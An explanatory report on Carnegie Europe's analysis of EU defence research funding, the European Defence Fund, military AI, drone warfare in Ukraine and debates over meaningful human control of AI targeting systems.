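# Carnegie Europe on AI, defence technology and European military innovation

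## Carnegie Europe and the EU's role in defence

Carnegie Europe is a foreign-policy think tank in Brussels and the European centre of the Washington-based Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. One of its subjects is the European Union's growing role in defence. For most of its history the EU left armies and weapons to its member states and to NATO, the military alliance that ties most of them to the United States. Since the late 2010s it has also funded military research from its own budget, including work on drones and artificial intelligence (AI), and Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022 made that spending more urgent. Raluca Csernatoni, a fellow at Carnegie Europe, is the centre's main author on this subject. She writes about who decides how the money is spent and who is responsible for the result when software helps a soldier choose a target.

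### The centre, its authors and its publications

The Endowment founded Carnegie Europe in 2007, according to the entry *Carnegie Europe* on nonproliferation.eu. Rosa Balfour directs it, and Carnegie Europe says its job is to bring a global perspective to Brussels and a European one to the rest of the world. The Endowment also has a China centre and centres in Beirut, New Delhi and Berlin, the last of which works on Russia and Eurasia. The Brussels office has been in the EU's Transparency Register, the public list of organisations that try to influence EU policy, since September 2015. LobbyFacts' *Carnegie Europe* entry, which draws on the register, lists 19 people, the equivalent of 14.25 full-time posts, and no declared lobbying costs for the year to June 2024, but non-commercial organisations have not had to report a lobbying budget since September 2021.

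The centre publishes its work on defence technology in several formats, which deserve different weight. Working papers are the longest and most heavily documented. The main one for this report is Csernatoni (2021), *The EU's Defense Ambitions*, a history of EU defence research based on official documents and expert reports. Strategic Europe is a commentary blog published on Tuesdays and Thursdays. Judy Dempsey edited it for twelve years, as she recalled in the Europe Inside Out episode *Has Europe Become More Strategic?*, and Rym Momtaz, a former journalist, edits it now. Its pieces run to about a thousand words and contain more argument than documentation. Europe Inside Out is the centre's podcast, which includes outside guests. In January 2026, Carnegie Europe fellow Thomas de Waal discussed the law and ethics of military AI with Csernatoni and Jessica Dorsey, who teaches at Utrecht University,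 in *Is Europe Ready for AI-Driven War?* (de Waal, Csernatoni and Dorsey 2026).

Csernatoni came to the subject as an academic. The Carnegie Endowment's profile *Raluca Csernatoni* lists a doctorate in international relations from Central European University, a professorship at the Brussels School of Governance, and a book she co-edited in 2020, *Emerging Security Technologies and EU Governance*. Her Carnegie papers reflect her interest in institutions and cover committees, budgets and lobbying more than how particular weapons perform.

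Readers easily confuse her work with that of colleagues across the Atlantic, because all of Carnegie's centres publish on one website. Sophia Besch, who also writes on European defence, belongs to the Europe Program in Washington. That programme coordinates with the Brussels centre, and Besch has appeared on the centre's podcast, but she is not one of its fellows. Carnegie's best-known military analysis of the war in Ukraine comes from a separate group, its Russia and Eurasia specialists. Carnegie takes no institutional positions on public policy and attributes every view to its author, but the press tends to attribute those views to Carnegie itself. When Csernatoni criticised the EU's lack of a plan in June 2026, IntelliNews ran the headline *Europe's defence tech push risks outpacing strategy, Carnegie warns*.

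### Funding

Carnegie Europe names outside funders on several of these publications. It thanks the Open Society Initiative for Europe, part of George Soros's philanthropic network, for funding Csernatoni's *The EU’s Defense Ambitions*. The Patrick J. McGovern Foundation, an American funder of AI projects, supported her *Governing Military AI Amid a Geopolitical Minefield* (2024). The foundation's AI grant also paid for a wider project she led on "The EU's Techno-Politics of AI", according to E-International Relations' *Interview* (2025).

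The EU also funds some of the analysis of its own policy. It finances EU Cyber Direct, a cyber diplomacy project in which Csernatoni leads a team. She produced her April 2026 commentary on AI targeting, *The Fog of AI War*, and the January podcast under that project. Both carry a disclaimer that the contents are the authors' sole responsibility and do not reflect the position of the EU or any other institution.

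A disclaimer establishes who is responsible for a text but doesn't show whether the funding influenced it. In the EU-financed commentary, Csernatoni urged Europe to lead on responsible military AI, but she had urged much the same in 2024 with the McGovern Foundation's support. Her sharpest criticisms, of weak democratic control in 2021 and missing strategy in June 2026, appeared in publications with no EU funding note. These texts by one author are far too few to show an effect in either direction, but they do suggest that her belief in a larger European role does not depend on who funds her work.

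### What the EU may do in defence

Two treaties of equal legal value set the EU's powers. The Treaty on European Union (TEU) contains the rules on foreign policy and defence. The Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) covers industry, research, trade and the single market. EU funding for defence research comes through the TFEU, which explains much of its form.

Article 42 TEU leaves military forces with the member states (European Union, 2012). The EU may run missions outside its territory to keep the peace, prevent conflict and strengthen international security, but only with soldiers and equipment that governments lend it. The Council of national ministers must approve such missions unanimously. A common defence would require the heads of state or government to agree unanimously, and each country would then have to adopt the decision under its own constitution.

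Article 42(7) obliges EU members to help one another "by all the means in their power" if their territory is attacked. But for countries that are also in NATO, the same paragraph names the alliance as the foundation of their collective defence and the forum for carrying it out. NATO is therefore responsible for planning Europe's defence against an invasion. The Martens Centre (2026), the think tank of the centre-right European People's Party, observes that efforts to build a full European defence union have repeatedly stalled, leaving hard security to NATO.

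Under Article 41(2) of the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on European Union*, the EU budget covers the running costs of the common foreign and security policy, except for "expenditure arising from operations having military or defence implications". Member states pay for those operations themselves, normally in proportion to their gross national product. Csernatoni describes this clause as the traditional obstacle to direct EU spending on military activities. However, it belongs to the foreign-policy chapter of the TEU and concerns only operations, which do not include developing a drone in a laboratory.

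This leaves room for the EU to act under the TFEU. Article 173, in the *Consolidated version of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union* (2020), allows the European Parliament and the Council to support industrial competitiveness, so long as they do not harmonise national laws. Article 182, in the official text from the European Union (2016), provides for a multiannual research programme with fixed objectives and a spending ceiling, which the EU carries out through specific programmes. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2021/697 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021), which created the European Defence Fund (EDF) for joint defence research and development, cites both articles as its legal basis. Csernatoni notes that the European Commission, the EU's executive, accordingly presents the fund as research and industrial policy, not defence policy.

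The EU can pay companies from several countries to develop a sensor or an armoured vehicle together, but these articles give it no power to make a government buy the result or to decide how an army uses it. Article 346 TFEU also lets governments set aside EU procurement law to protect essential security interests, and Csernatoni found that they regularly do.

The choice of treaty also changes who holds power in Brussels. Defence policy is *intergovernmental*, meaning that governments cooperate and each keeps a veto. The European Defence Agency works this way, helping member states identify military needs and coordinate research under the Council's authority. Industrial and research policy is largely *supranational*, meaning that governments have transferred some of their authority to common institutions, and the Commission drafts the programmes and manages the money. A defence fund with an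 industrial legal basis therefore gives the Commission a role in a field that governments had kept for themselves. Csernatoni regards this role, more than the sums involved, as the real novelty.

In 2024 Csernatoni wrote that security and defence "are not EU competencies", which is not quite exact. Article 2(4) TFEU, in the consolidated text from the European Union (2012), gives the EU competence in foreign and security matters, including the gradual development of a shared defence policy. However, the EU cannot use that competence over a government's objection. The politics have also changed less than the budgets. In June 2026 Csernatoni (2026), in *Europe Needs a Strategy for Its Turn to New Defense Tech*, reported that several governments remained wary of Commission-led defence projects and insisted that the choice of capabilities belongs to member states and NATO.

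### From strategic autonomy to technological sovereignty

*Dual-use* items are goods, software and technology with both civilian and military uses. The EU's legal definition, which Csernatoni quotes, also covers items that could help someone make nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. The term matters because EU research programmes could fund dual-use technology long before they could fund weapons, and large arms companies benefited from these programmes.

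The EU and NATO use the term *emerging and disruptive technologies* for technologies they expect to change warfare. The term is more a list than a definition, and the list changes. In 2021 Csernatoni included cybersecurity, drones, secure networks, space technology, AI and quantum technology, and by June 2026 had added autonomy, connectivity and data infrastructure.

*Strategic autonomy* has the longest history. In *The EU's Rise as a Defense Technological Power* (August 2021), Csernatoni traces it to French strategic thinking. From the 1990s it meant only that the EU should be able to run a medium-sized crisis mission in its neighbourhood without the United States or NATO. The EU's Global Strategy of 2016 is usually credited with putting the term on the agenda, although officials had discussed the substance for years. The term then came into wider use. Josep Borrell, then the EU's foreign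 policy chief, called it a "process of political survival" and wanted to extend it beyond defence. The Commission under Ursula von der Leyen began to speak of technological, digital and data sovereignty. The pandemic gave these terms more force by exposing Europe's reliance on distant suppliers.

Technological sovereignty is strategic autonomy applied to technology. It means that Europe controls the technologies it depends on, or at least has assured access to them. Csernatoni calls the idea "conceptually ambiguous" and tries to define it more precisely by sorting EU activity into four dimensions.

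Csernatoni lists defence research and capabilities first, with the European Defence Fund as the main instrument. Governments had cut the fund well below the Commission's proposal, and up to 8 per cent of it was to go to disruptive technologies. She doubted that this was enough for research with a high risk of failure.

Her second dimension is civilian innovation and digitalisation. In February 2021 the Commission published an action plan to connect civil, defence and space research. The Commission wanted to encourage *spin-offs*, in which defence and space research yields civilian products, and *spin-ins*, in which the military takes up civilian inventions. It also promised an observatory to track critical technologies and find where Europe depended on others. Csernatoni counted thirty-one uses of the word "synergies" in the seventeen-page plan. She thought the synergies would be hard to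 achieve, because research budgets were small and the civil, defence and space industries work in different and sometimes conflicting ways.

The third dimension, resilient infrastructure and supply, is mostly about avoiding outside pressure. It includes common security measures for 5G networks, which responded to worries about Chinese equipment, and the screening of foreign investments, which began operating in October 2020. It also includes efforts to secure raw materials and computer chips. Csernatoni warned that Europe would need years to build a cutting-edge chip industry.

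Regulation is the fourth, and the EU was already strong in it. Its data protection law had shaped practice far beyond Europe, and in April 2021 the Commission proposed an AI Act that sorts uses of AI by their risk. Csernatoni worried that Europe might write rules for technology that others invent. She argued that to lead in setting standards, it also had to develop the technology.

In 2021, Csernatoni doubted that the four dimensions added up to one policy. Most of the initiatives were new, the EU had only begun to connect their budgets, and success depended on cooperation among EU institutions, governments and companies. She concluded that "the jury is still out". The EU treaties partly explain the difficulty, though she does not develop this point. Investment screening and export controls fall under trade policy, where the EU has exclusive powers. The AI Act rests largely on the single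 market, where the EU shares powers with national governments. In industrial policy it may only support what governments do, and in defence it needs their unanimous consent. The EU therefore has the most power in the least military areas, and no single institution can direct all four dimensions.

Another weakness of the scheme is that nearly any EU technology programme fits under one of its four headings. The 2021 article offers no way to tell whether Europe has become more sovereign or has only launched more programmes. Csernatoni came closer to a test in June 2026, when she asked whether Europe could keep operating and making decisions if a supplier became unreliable. She rejected self-sufficiency as unaffordable and undesirable, citing estimates that the EU imports around 80 per cent of its digital infrastructure. By her standard, a European army could keep using an American cloud service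 as long as it could still fight if the provider cut it off.

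## From security research to the European Defence Fund, 2004 to 2023

EU money first reached military technology through civilian research. In her December 2021 working paper, Csernatoni traces this funding from a small security programme begun in 2004 to the European Defence Fund (EDF) of 2021. She argues that arms companies helped to design the programmes that later gave them grants, and that parliaments had too little say.

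### Dual-use research under civilian rules

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, European officials came to see policing, border control and defence as overlapping problems. In 2003 the Commission set up a Group of Personalities on Security Research to advise it. The members included politicians, defence ministry officials, heads of research institutes, and senior figures from BAE Systems, Thales, Indra, Diehl, EADS (now Airbus) and Finmeccanica (now Leonardo). Their 2004 report recommended a European research programme to "bridge the gap between civil and defence research".

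The Commission ran a trial programme for security research from 2004 to 2006, then made it a regular part of the framework programmes, the multi-year budgets through which the EU funds civilian science. The rules barred grants for specifically military projects but allowed dual-use technology, and consortia led by Airbus, Thales, Leonardo and other arms companies received some of the money. Csernatoni calls the dual-use label a "loophole and backdoor". She reports that such funding was an "unofficial secret" within the Commission's research department.

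Much of the interest was in drones. In 2013 the EU's national leaders singled them out for dual-use research. Two years later, advisers on the security part of Horizon 2020, the framework programme for 2014 to 2020, recommended more money for drones that could watch coasts and borders, citing "migratory pressures". A drone that can follow a smuggler's boat for hours can also follow a warship, so a company could use a civilian grant to develop much of the technology for a military drone.

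These cases show that arms companies drew on civilian budgets for technology that armies could use, but they don't show how much of it armies later used. Csernatoni also cites a 2014 study for the European Parliament, which found that security research was mainly at the "service of industry rather than society". That finding is about who benefited, and a grant can benefit an arms company without producing anything military.

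### The first defence budgets

The Commission at first refused to fund defence research openly. In the early 2010s Catherine Ashton, then the EU's foreign policy chief, wanted to use EU funds for it, but the Commission under José Manuel Barroso turned her down. The financial crisis had left no room for a larger budget, so the money would have come out of civilian research. Officials also feared that defence money would strengthen the European Defence Agency, which answers to national governments, at the Commission's expense.

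The European Parliament broke the deadlock in autumn 2014 by creating the Pilot Project on Defence Research, with about €1.4 million. It was the first time the EU budget had paid for research explicitly labelled as military. The European Defence Agency ran it and chose three projects. SPIDER was a surveillance system to help soldiers find their way inside buildings during urban combat. TRAWA worked on standards for the equipment that stops drones from hitting other aircraft. EuroSWARM aimed to show that different types of unarmed, unmanned sensor platforms could operate together as a swarm.

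The Preparatory Action on Defence Research followed, with €90 million for 2017 to 2019. Its largest project was OCEAN2020, in which Leonardo led 43 partners from 15 member states, including the Italian, Lithuanian and Portuguese navies. They worked on fitting unmanned aircraft, ships and submarines into a fleet to watch a stretch of sea and intercept vessels there. Csernatoni puts the project's budget at roughly €35 million, which probably includes money from another year or source, since she gives €25 million for the whole 2017 call for proposals. The last call, in 2019, supported a swarm of autonomous ground vehicles for infantry and a feasibility study of an electromagnetic railgun, a long-range artillery weapon.

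The European Defence Industrial Development Programme moved the EU from research to product development. Its budget was €500 million for 2019 and 2020. Companies competed for most of this, but the Commission awarded €137 million, or 27 per cent, without competition. Airbus, Dassault and Leonardo received €100 million for the Eurodrone, a large long-endurance drone. Thales, Leonardo and Indra received €37 million for ESSOR, a secure military radio.

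Csernatoni warned that these direct awards could set a dangerous precedent. Italy feared that EU money would end up with Franco-German groups, and smaller states feared that they would get nothing. Italy's fear fits these two awards poorly, since the Italian company Leonardo took part in both. The smaller states had a better case because, as Csernatoni explains, the Commission makes direct awards based on efficiency and doesn't have to spread the money among countries.

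### How the European Defence Fund works

The EDF combines research and development in one programme for 2021 to 2027. The Commission had proposed €13 billion, but in December 2020 negotiators for the governments and the Parliament settled on €7.953 billion, 39 per cent less. Of this, €2.651 billion was for research and €5.302 billion for development.

Sources disagree about when the fund began, partly because they mean different events. Besch (2019), in *The European Commission in EU Defense Industrial Policy*, dates its launch to 2017, when the Commission proposed it. Csernatoni gives 2019, when the Parliament first voted on it. Legally the fund dates from 2021, when a regulation created it. Csernatoni also places the creation of DG DEFIS, the Commission department that manages the fund, in 2021. This looks too late, because Ursula von der Leyen announced the department on 10 September 2019,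 and Csernatoni's appendix lists it as the body that carried out the 2019–2020 development programme.

Each year the Commission drafts a work programme listing the topics it will fund. National governments keep some control through a committee of their representatives, which the European Defence Agency and the EU's diplomatic service attend as observers. Companies and research institutes then form consortia and compete for the funding. Under the 2021 regulation, a consortium normally needs at least three participants from three different countries. American and British companies may join in some circumstances, but Besch notes that they would receive no EU money and have little control over the resulting intellectual property.

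The EU may pay all eligible costs of research, but it pays only a share of development costs. That share can be as low as 20 per cent for a prototype, before bonuses, and governments or companies pay the rest. A government that dislikes a development project can therefore leave it short of money by withholding its contribution.

According to Csernatoni, short deadlines and complicated rules favour companies that already have partners abroad. Figures from ENAAT (2025), a network of campaigners against the arms trade, are consistent with this. In the first round, the Commission chose 60 of 142 proposals and awarded €1.166 billion, and the five most successful companies received more than 30 per cent of the money. But large companies lead large projects, so they would probably have done well under simpler rules too.

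The regulation reserves 4 to 8 per cent of the fund for disruptive technologies. On a budget of €7.953 billion, that is €318 million to €636 million over seven years, or €45 million to €91 million a year. EU governments spent €13 billion on defence research and development in 2024, according to Euronews (2026), so even €91 million is only 0.7 per cent of their annual spending. The United States spent €138 billion that year. These figures support Csernatoni's doubts about the size of the reserve. She also found it unclear what officials meant by "disruptive" in the 2019 call, and a vague definition makes it easier to meet the quota with ordinary projects.

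By December 2025 the Commission had invested more than €4 billion through the fund. It had also put close to €1 billion into drones and defences against them, including spending under an earlier programme. Wall's *EU Earmarks €1B For Defense Research Programs* reported that the EU added €1.07 billion for 57 projects in 2026. Some of that money is for loitering munitions, which circle over an area until they find a target and then crash into it. The EuroSWARM platforms of the earlier Pilot Project, by contrast, carried no weapons.

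The European Commission's *From AI to Quantum* (2025) puts the fund's total at "nearly €7.3 billion", about €650 million below the amount in the 2021 regulation. The older figure is what the EU originally set aside, and the newer one is what the Commission counted at the end of 2025. Transfers to later defence programmes would account for the difference, but the article does not explain it. On the lower total, the reserve for disruptive technologies falls to between €292 million and €584 million.

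### Did arms companies set the agenda?

Csernatoni calls the network behind these programmes a European defence technological and industrial complex. She adapts the idea of a military-industrial complex, in which armed forces, arms makers and politicians share an interest in military spending. Her version also includes EU institutions and agencies, lobby groups and outside experts, who compete as well as cooperate. She says she uses the concept "in a polemical manner".

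Her main evidence is the membership of the advisory groups. In 2015 the Commission convened a second Group of Personalities, on defence research. By ENAAT's count, six of the group's 16 members came from arms companies, one from the industry's lobby association (ASD) and two from institutes involved in arms research. ENAAT describes the group's February 2016 report as the basis for the Commission's EDF proposal. People also moved between EU bodies and the arms industry. Burkard Schmitt wrote the 2004 report on security research while he worked for an EU agency, and by 2021 he was ASD's director for defence and security.

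A company with a seat on a committee has access to officials but may not change their decisions. ENAAT comes closer to showing influence with its claim that sentences from the arms lobby reappeared in the calls for proposals, then in the companies' applications and finally in the public descriptions of the projects. The repetition in applications and project descriptions proves little, because applicants routinely copy the wording of a call. Lobby wording in the calls themselves would matter a great deal, since it would mean that companies helped write the specifications for money they then competed to win. Even so, officials might have borrowed a technical description from industry for something they had already decided to fund.

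The timing weakens any account that gives companies the leading role, because they had been advising the Commission since 2003 and for years it still refused to fund defence research. Besch attributes the later change mostly to governments, which were reacting to wars near Europe's borders, terrorist attacks, Britain's decision to leave the EU and doubts about American protection. When governments sought plans, the Commission had them ready. The same governments then cut the proposed fund by more than a third, which an industry in control of the agenda would be unlikely to choose. Csernatoni says she gives member states less attention. Her evidence shows that companies were close to the process throughout, but it can't establish how much they changed the outcome.

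The Parliament started the Pilot Project, which she treats as a breakthrough. This is also awkward for her account, but the project fits the network she describes better than it first appears to. Michael Gahler, the member who led the Parliament's effort, belonged to the second Group of Personalities. By 2021 he was also president of the Kangaroo Group, a forum where members of the Parliament meet companies such as Airbus, Safran and the missile maker MBDA.

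Many of Gahler's colleagues disagreed with him. In April 2019 the Parliament backed the EDF by 328 votes to 231. Besch reports that some members opposed any larger EU role in defence, while others objected to the industry's involvement in drafting the proposal. The latter also raised ethical concerns about spending on disruptive technologies, which could include AI and robotics.

The Parliament had a vote on the fund, and it decides the EU budget jointly with the governments. It has less influence once the money is available, when the Commission and the national representatives settle the yearly topics. Csernatoni adds that members lack technical expertise and that military secrecy makes scrutiny harder. She wants the European and national parliaments to have a larger role in evaluating the programmes, with adequate resources, and civil society organisations to be involved too. Besch also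 wanted the Parliament more involved. She reported campaigners' concern that the Commission, which is less accountable to voters than national governments, would make defence policy less transparent. This criticism is stronger than the claim about corporate influence, because it holds even if the companies never changed a decision.

### Would the fund produce usable equipment?

Besch, then at the Centre for European Reform, thought the fund should be judged by what it gave European armed forces, not only by whether it helped companies win market share. She saw a difficulty in the fund's legal basis in industrial policy, which pushes the Commission to put competitiveness first. She called the money a "carrot", after the Commission's earlier procurement rules had proved a weak stick. But a government that finds the conditions too cumbersome can still develop its next fighter jet with a few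 chosen partners or buy one from the United States.

Arms exports were another obstacle. Governments, especially France, had insisted that EU funding must not affect their decisions on exports. Besch argued that countries will develop a weapon together only if they trust one another to supply the parts, including for sales outside the EU. A country that is counting on export sales has a reason to build the weapon alone if a partner can block them.

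Brattberg and Valášek (2019) were also cautious in *EU Defense Cooperation*, co-published with Carnegie Europe. They thought the fund was unlikely to transform the European defence market soon, even though they still expected it to have €13 billion. They wanted both industry and the military to drive the fund, and the Commission to report every year on whether projects met governments' military needs. Csernatoni sees industry's role as a democratic problem, whereas Brattberg and Valášek treat it as a condition of success. The two views can be reconciled if armed forces decide what they need and companies advise on what they can build, but someone outside both groups would have to check the result.

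Brattberg and Valášek thank Csernatoni for reviewing their draft, and she thanks Besch for comments on hers, so any agreement among them is not fully independent.

Besch's test is still hard to apply in 2026. The European Commission says many of the technologies are already becoming "concrete capabilities", but its figures are for money spent. Weapons take many years to develop, so a lack of finished equipment at this stage would not prove the fund had failed. A list of the projects whose results armed forces have bought would be better evidence.

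### AI in the programmes

Csernatoni's *Weaponizing Innovation? Mapping Artificial Intelligence-enabled Security and Defence in the EU*, from July 2023, examines AI in the same programmes. The EU Non-Proliferation and Disarmament Consortium issued it, and the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) publishes it. The paper starts with the swarm research in the Pilot Project, then covers AI projects under the Preparatory Action, the development programme and the EDF, along with the European Defence Agency's own initiatives.

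Two projects give an idea of the programmes' scale. Under the Preparatory Action, a consortium received €1.55 million for AIDED, which used AI to help ground robots and drones find explosive devices. Shephard Media's *EDA's AIDED project showcases autonomous UGV and UAS collaboration* reports that it reached technology readiness level three to four. These levels, out of nine, describe technology that works in the laboratory but is far from ready for use. The development programme supported AI4DEF, a project of 21 companies and institutes that ran until November 2024. One of them, the technology company Arctur, says its task was to help design a shared "LabStore" for military AI.

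In its first round, the EDF allocated €25.57 million to four projects devoted to AI, according to Shephard Media's *European Commission allocates over €25.5 million to AI projects*. The projects covered satellite image analysis, cyber defence, language processing and better AI for military applications. They received about 2 per cent of the round's funding.

Csernatoni found no EU strategy that set out a position on military AI and its responsible development and use. Without one, she warned, the projects risked becoming "scattered pieces of an absent overarching intellectual puzzle". She wanted the EU to state its aims for military AI and how armed forces should research and field it responsibly. She also feared that if the EU came to treat AI as the normal answer to security problems, it would legitimise a militaristic idea of innovation that conflicts with its promise of trustworthy and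 human-centred AI.

The small and varied projects fit her description, but counting only projects with AI in their title understates the EU's involvement. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) notes that multiple EDF projects integrate AI, and a drone or radar project may depend on AI without officials classifying it as an AI project. The lack of a strategy matters more if AI is spreading through such projects.

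The EU did have one relevant rule. As CMS's *AI in Defence in Europe* (2026) explains, the EDF makes human control a condition of its support. The condition applies only to what companies develop with the fund's money, so national armies can still buy AI elsewhere and use it under their own rules.

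## The war in Ukraine and the debate on military AI, 2022 to 2026

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, both sides came to rely on drones and, increasingly, on AI. Carnegie's Russia and Eurasia specialists studied how the fighting changed. Csernatoni asked who would set limits on the technology in July 2024 and again in April 2026, when she also drew on the wars in Gaza and Iran.

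### What the war changed

In 2022 seven Ukrainian companies made about 5,000 drones a year. By 2025 more than 500 companies were making 4.5 million first-person-view drones, which pilots steer using goggles that show the view from the drone's camera. These figures come from Molloy's *Drones in Modern Warfare (2024-2026)*, a study for the Australian Army Research Centre. The study gives the increase as 900 per cent, but it is 900-fold. Molloy also reports that Ukrainian forces used just over 200,000 drones a month in 2025, or about 2.4 million for the year, so many of the drones may not have reached the front.

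Zagorodnyuk (2026), in *The New Revolution in Military Affairs*, uses the term "affordable precise mass" for accurate weapons that are cheap enough to use in large numbers. He was Ukraine's defence minister from 2019 to 2020 and writes for Carnegie's Russia and Eurasia Program. From the 1990s, Western armies bought small numbers of accurate, expensive weapons, but commercial parts and open-source software have since lowered the price of accuracy. Drones now spot and strike any large group of soldiers near the front, so Russia often attacks with only a few soldiers at a time. Even when fighter jets control the sky at high altitude, small drones can still fly just above the ground.

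Zvenyhorodskyi (2026), in *In Russia’s Long Drone Shadow*, also for the Russia and Eurasia Program, describes how Russia adapted too, upgrading Iranian Shahed drones and producing the Geran-2, which can fly up to 2,500 kilometres. In September 2025 about twenty Russian drones crossed into Poland. NATO shot some down and then set up patrols that relied mainly on fighter jets. Zagorodnyuk notes that the interceptions cost far more than the drones, an expense an alliance can afford for twenty drones but not for hundreds every night. Zvenyhorodskyi thinks Russia is testing Europe's defences and that Europe needs Ukraine's help to improve them.

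Electronic jamming has driven much of the technical change. A jammer drowns out the radio link between pilot and drone, so Ukrainian units kept changing frequencies. In 2023 most of their drones used the 868 and 915 megahertz bands, but by 2025 they were spread between about 300 and 1,200 megahertz. Units modify drones in their own workshops and send feedback directly to manufacturers, which can change a design within weeks. Since 2024 some drones have trailed a fibre-optic cable that carries the pilot's signal, which jammers can't block. Others use *computer vision*, software that recognises objects in camera images, to steer the last stretch after the radio link fails.

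This gives armies a practical reason to make drones more autonomous, even if no commander wants to remove people from the decision. When software takes over the final approach, the pilot has to make the last decision earlier and has less chance to correct a mistake. For now the changes are limited. *Mapping the MilTech War*, a study by the French think tank Ifri, found that AI in Ukraine mainly speeds up data analysis, navigation and target identification, while people keep control of lethal decisions. Zagorodnyuk agrees that fully autonomous weapons are immature and often perform below expectations. Csernatoni reports that AI retrained on classified battlefield data has raised the rate at which Ukrainian drones engage targets, but she gives no figure.

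Civilian companies are also part of the fighting. In 2024 Csernatoni pointed to two American firms, Palantir and Clearview AI, that supplied data analysis for drone strikes and surveillance. Ifri concludes that Ukraine could not sustain its pace of operations without commercial satellites, and warns about dependence on a single provider. In February 2026 Ukraine restricted Russia's use of the American satellite internet service Starlink on long-range drones, which showed how much one company's network can matter to both armies.

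Drone units make up 20 per cent of Ukraine's military personnel and cause more than 80 per cent of enemy casualties, according to Zagorodnyuk. Shortages of artillery shells have at times raised the drones' share by limiting Ukraine's other firepower, and casualties don't measure who is winning, so the figures don't show that drones decide wars. Cheap drones have so far mostly helped defenders by making it hard for either side to advance. Zagorodnyuk himself says Ukraine still needs armour and artillery. Ifri adds that light drones carry small payloads, so they can wear down an enemy over time but cannot replace the scarce missiles that do the most damage.

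### Csernatoni's case for European rules

The AI Act, the EU's main law on AI, excludes military systems because national security is the responsibility of the member states. In July 2024 Csernatoni called this justification "increasingly feeble". She argued that military AI has effects across borders and that the European Defence Fund shows governments can work together on defence through the EU. Her point about the fund is weak, because governments can accept its money without accepting common rules on targeting.

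She also found the international efforts too weak. In February 2023 the Netherlands and South Korea held the first summit on Responsible Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain (REAIM). The United States launched a political declaration on the same subject there, and in December the UN General Assembly passed a resolution on autonomous weapons. None of the three was binding. Meanwhile, companies were changing their own rules, and in January 2024 OpenAI dropped an explicit ban on military uses of its models.

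Csernatoni wanted the EU to build a coalition for global rules and to seek a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, which attack without a person's judgement and control. She also proposed a European framework for military and dual-use AI based on the risk tiers of the AI Act, which bans a few uses, regulates high-risk ones strictly and leaves most others alone. She did not assign military uses to tiers, but one could imagine light rules for supply software, strict rules for software that recommends targets and a ban on weapons that choose their own targets. This would address her complaint that the debate concentrates on killer robots and neglects the rest of military AI. The EU could more easily make such rules a condition of its own defence grants than impose them on national armies.

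### What became of the talks

The American position has since reversed. Pearson reports in *Military AI and the limits of multilateralism* that the United States and China both refused to sign a non-binding declaration at the REAIM summit in Spain in February 2026. The UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on military AI in general, also non-binding.

The UN secretary-general had called for a treaty by 2026 that would ban autonomous weapons operating without human control and regulate the rest. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) reports that the 128 parties to the UN's Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons met in Geneva in November 2026 and could not agree to negotiate such a treaty. Russia would not accept the word "negotiate", according to *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026). The parties agreed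 only to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument" and left its legal status open.

Something like Csernatoni's coalition exists. More than 100 states had pushed for a new law, and Austria, Belgium and Ireland were among the seven leading the effort, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026), which summarises a report in the Guardian. But the convention works by consensus, so one government can block an agreement. The supporters could negotiate a treaty elsewhere, as governments did for the 1997 ban on landmines. It would set a standard for its members, but the countries with the most advanced weapons could stay out.

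Within the EU, the AI Act still exempts defence, and Csernatoni was still asking for enforceable European limits in April 2026.

### The fog of AI war

Csernatoni's commentary of that month, *The Fog of AI War*, begins with the benefits of military AI. Machines can enter dangerous areas ahead of soldiers. Israeli command systems assign each incoming missile to an American or Israeli battery to avoid wasting interceptors. The American LUCAS attack drone, which entered combat against Iran in February 2026, recognises objects visually rather than relying on fixed satellite coordinates. Csernatoni says this reduces civilian harm compared with the Iranian drone it was copied from, but she offers no casualty data, and software can misidentify objects.

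Csernatoni's main argument is that AI gives commanders scores, lists and recommendations faster than anyone can assess them, whereas commanders in earlier wars had too little information. The numbers also look more certain than they are. A person still approves each strike but has no time to question the software. She compares this approval to a signature on a document, which shows who signed but not whether they thought about it.

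Diplomats and lawyers use the term *meaningful human control* for what is missing, although they disagree about its definition. For Csernatoni, meaningful judgement requires a person to check the identification of the target, weigh the expected civilian harm against the military advantage, and decide whether to strike. In *How to Prevent the “Guernica of AI”*, a paper for the think tank cep, Küsters and Conradie (2026) use two tests from the philosophical literature. The system's behaviour must reflect the relevant human reasons, and an identifiable person must understand the system well enough to be morally responsible for its use. An officer who clicks "approve" without knowing why the software chose a target would fail the second test. Küsters and Conradie add that people tend to trust automated advice even when other information contradicts it, especially under stress.

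Csernatoni concludes that responsibility spreads among developers, data engineers, procurement officials, operators and commanders "until responsibility disappears". This goes too far as a statement of law, because the people who order and approve a strike remain legally responsible for it, although AI can make their fault harder to prove. Companies that build the same software for civilian and military customers further complicate the question of responsibility, a problem de Waal and colleagues discussed in their January 2026 podcast.

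### Where the Gaza figures come from

Csernatoni's strongest evidence concerns two Israeli systems. *Lavender* reportedly gave almost everyone in Gaza a score from 1 to 100 for how closely they resembled known militants, and *Gospel* recommends buildings, equipment and other targets. Both are decision-support systems, because a person formally decides on each strike. She writes that analysts spent an average of twenty seconds on each Lavender recommendation.

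The twenty-second figure comes from an April 2024 investigation by Yuval Abraham for +972 Magazine and Local Call. In the extract published by Longreads (2024), one unnamed source describes spending about "20 seconds" on each target, mainly to check that the target was male. This is one officer's account of their own practice, not an average. Meyer (2024), in *Israel’s reported use of AI in its Gaza war*, writes that other sources also described checks lasting seconds, but could not verify their accounts. The list reportedly reached 37,000 people, and the sources put the error rate at about 10 per cent. If that rate held for the whole list, the system had wrongly marked some 3,700 people as militants.

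Csernatoni also writes that Gospel produced 200 targets in under two weeks, whereas officers might have produced fifty in a year, which is roughly a hundredfold increase in pace. These figures likely come from Tal Mimran, a lecturer in Jerusalem who had worked on targeting for the Israeli government and is cited in *Israel is using an AI system to find targets in Gaza* (Brumfiel, 2023). Mimran said that twenty officers might produce 50 to 100 targets in 300 days, and he thought Gospel and related systems could suggest about 200 in 10 to 12 days. That would be 50 to 120 times as fast, and Csernatoni used the lower figure for the officers.

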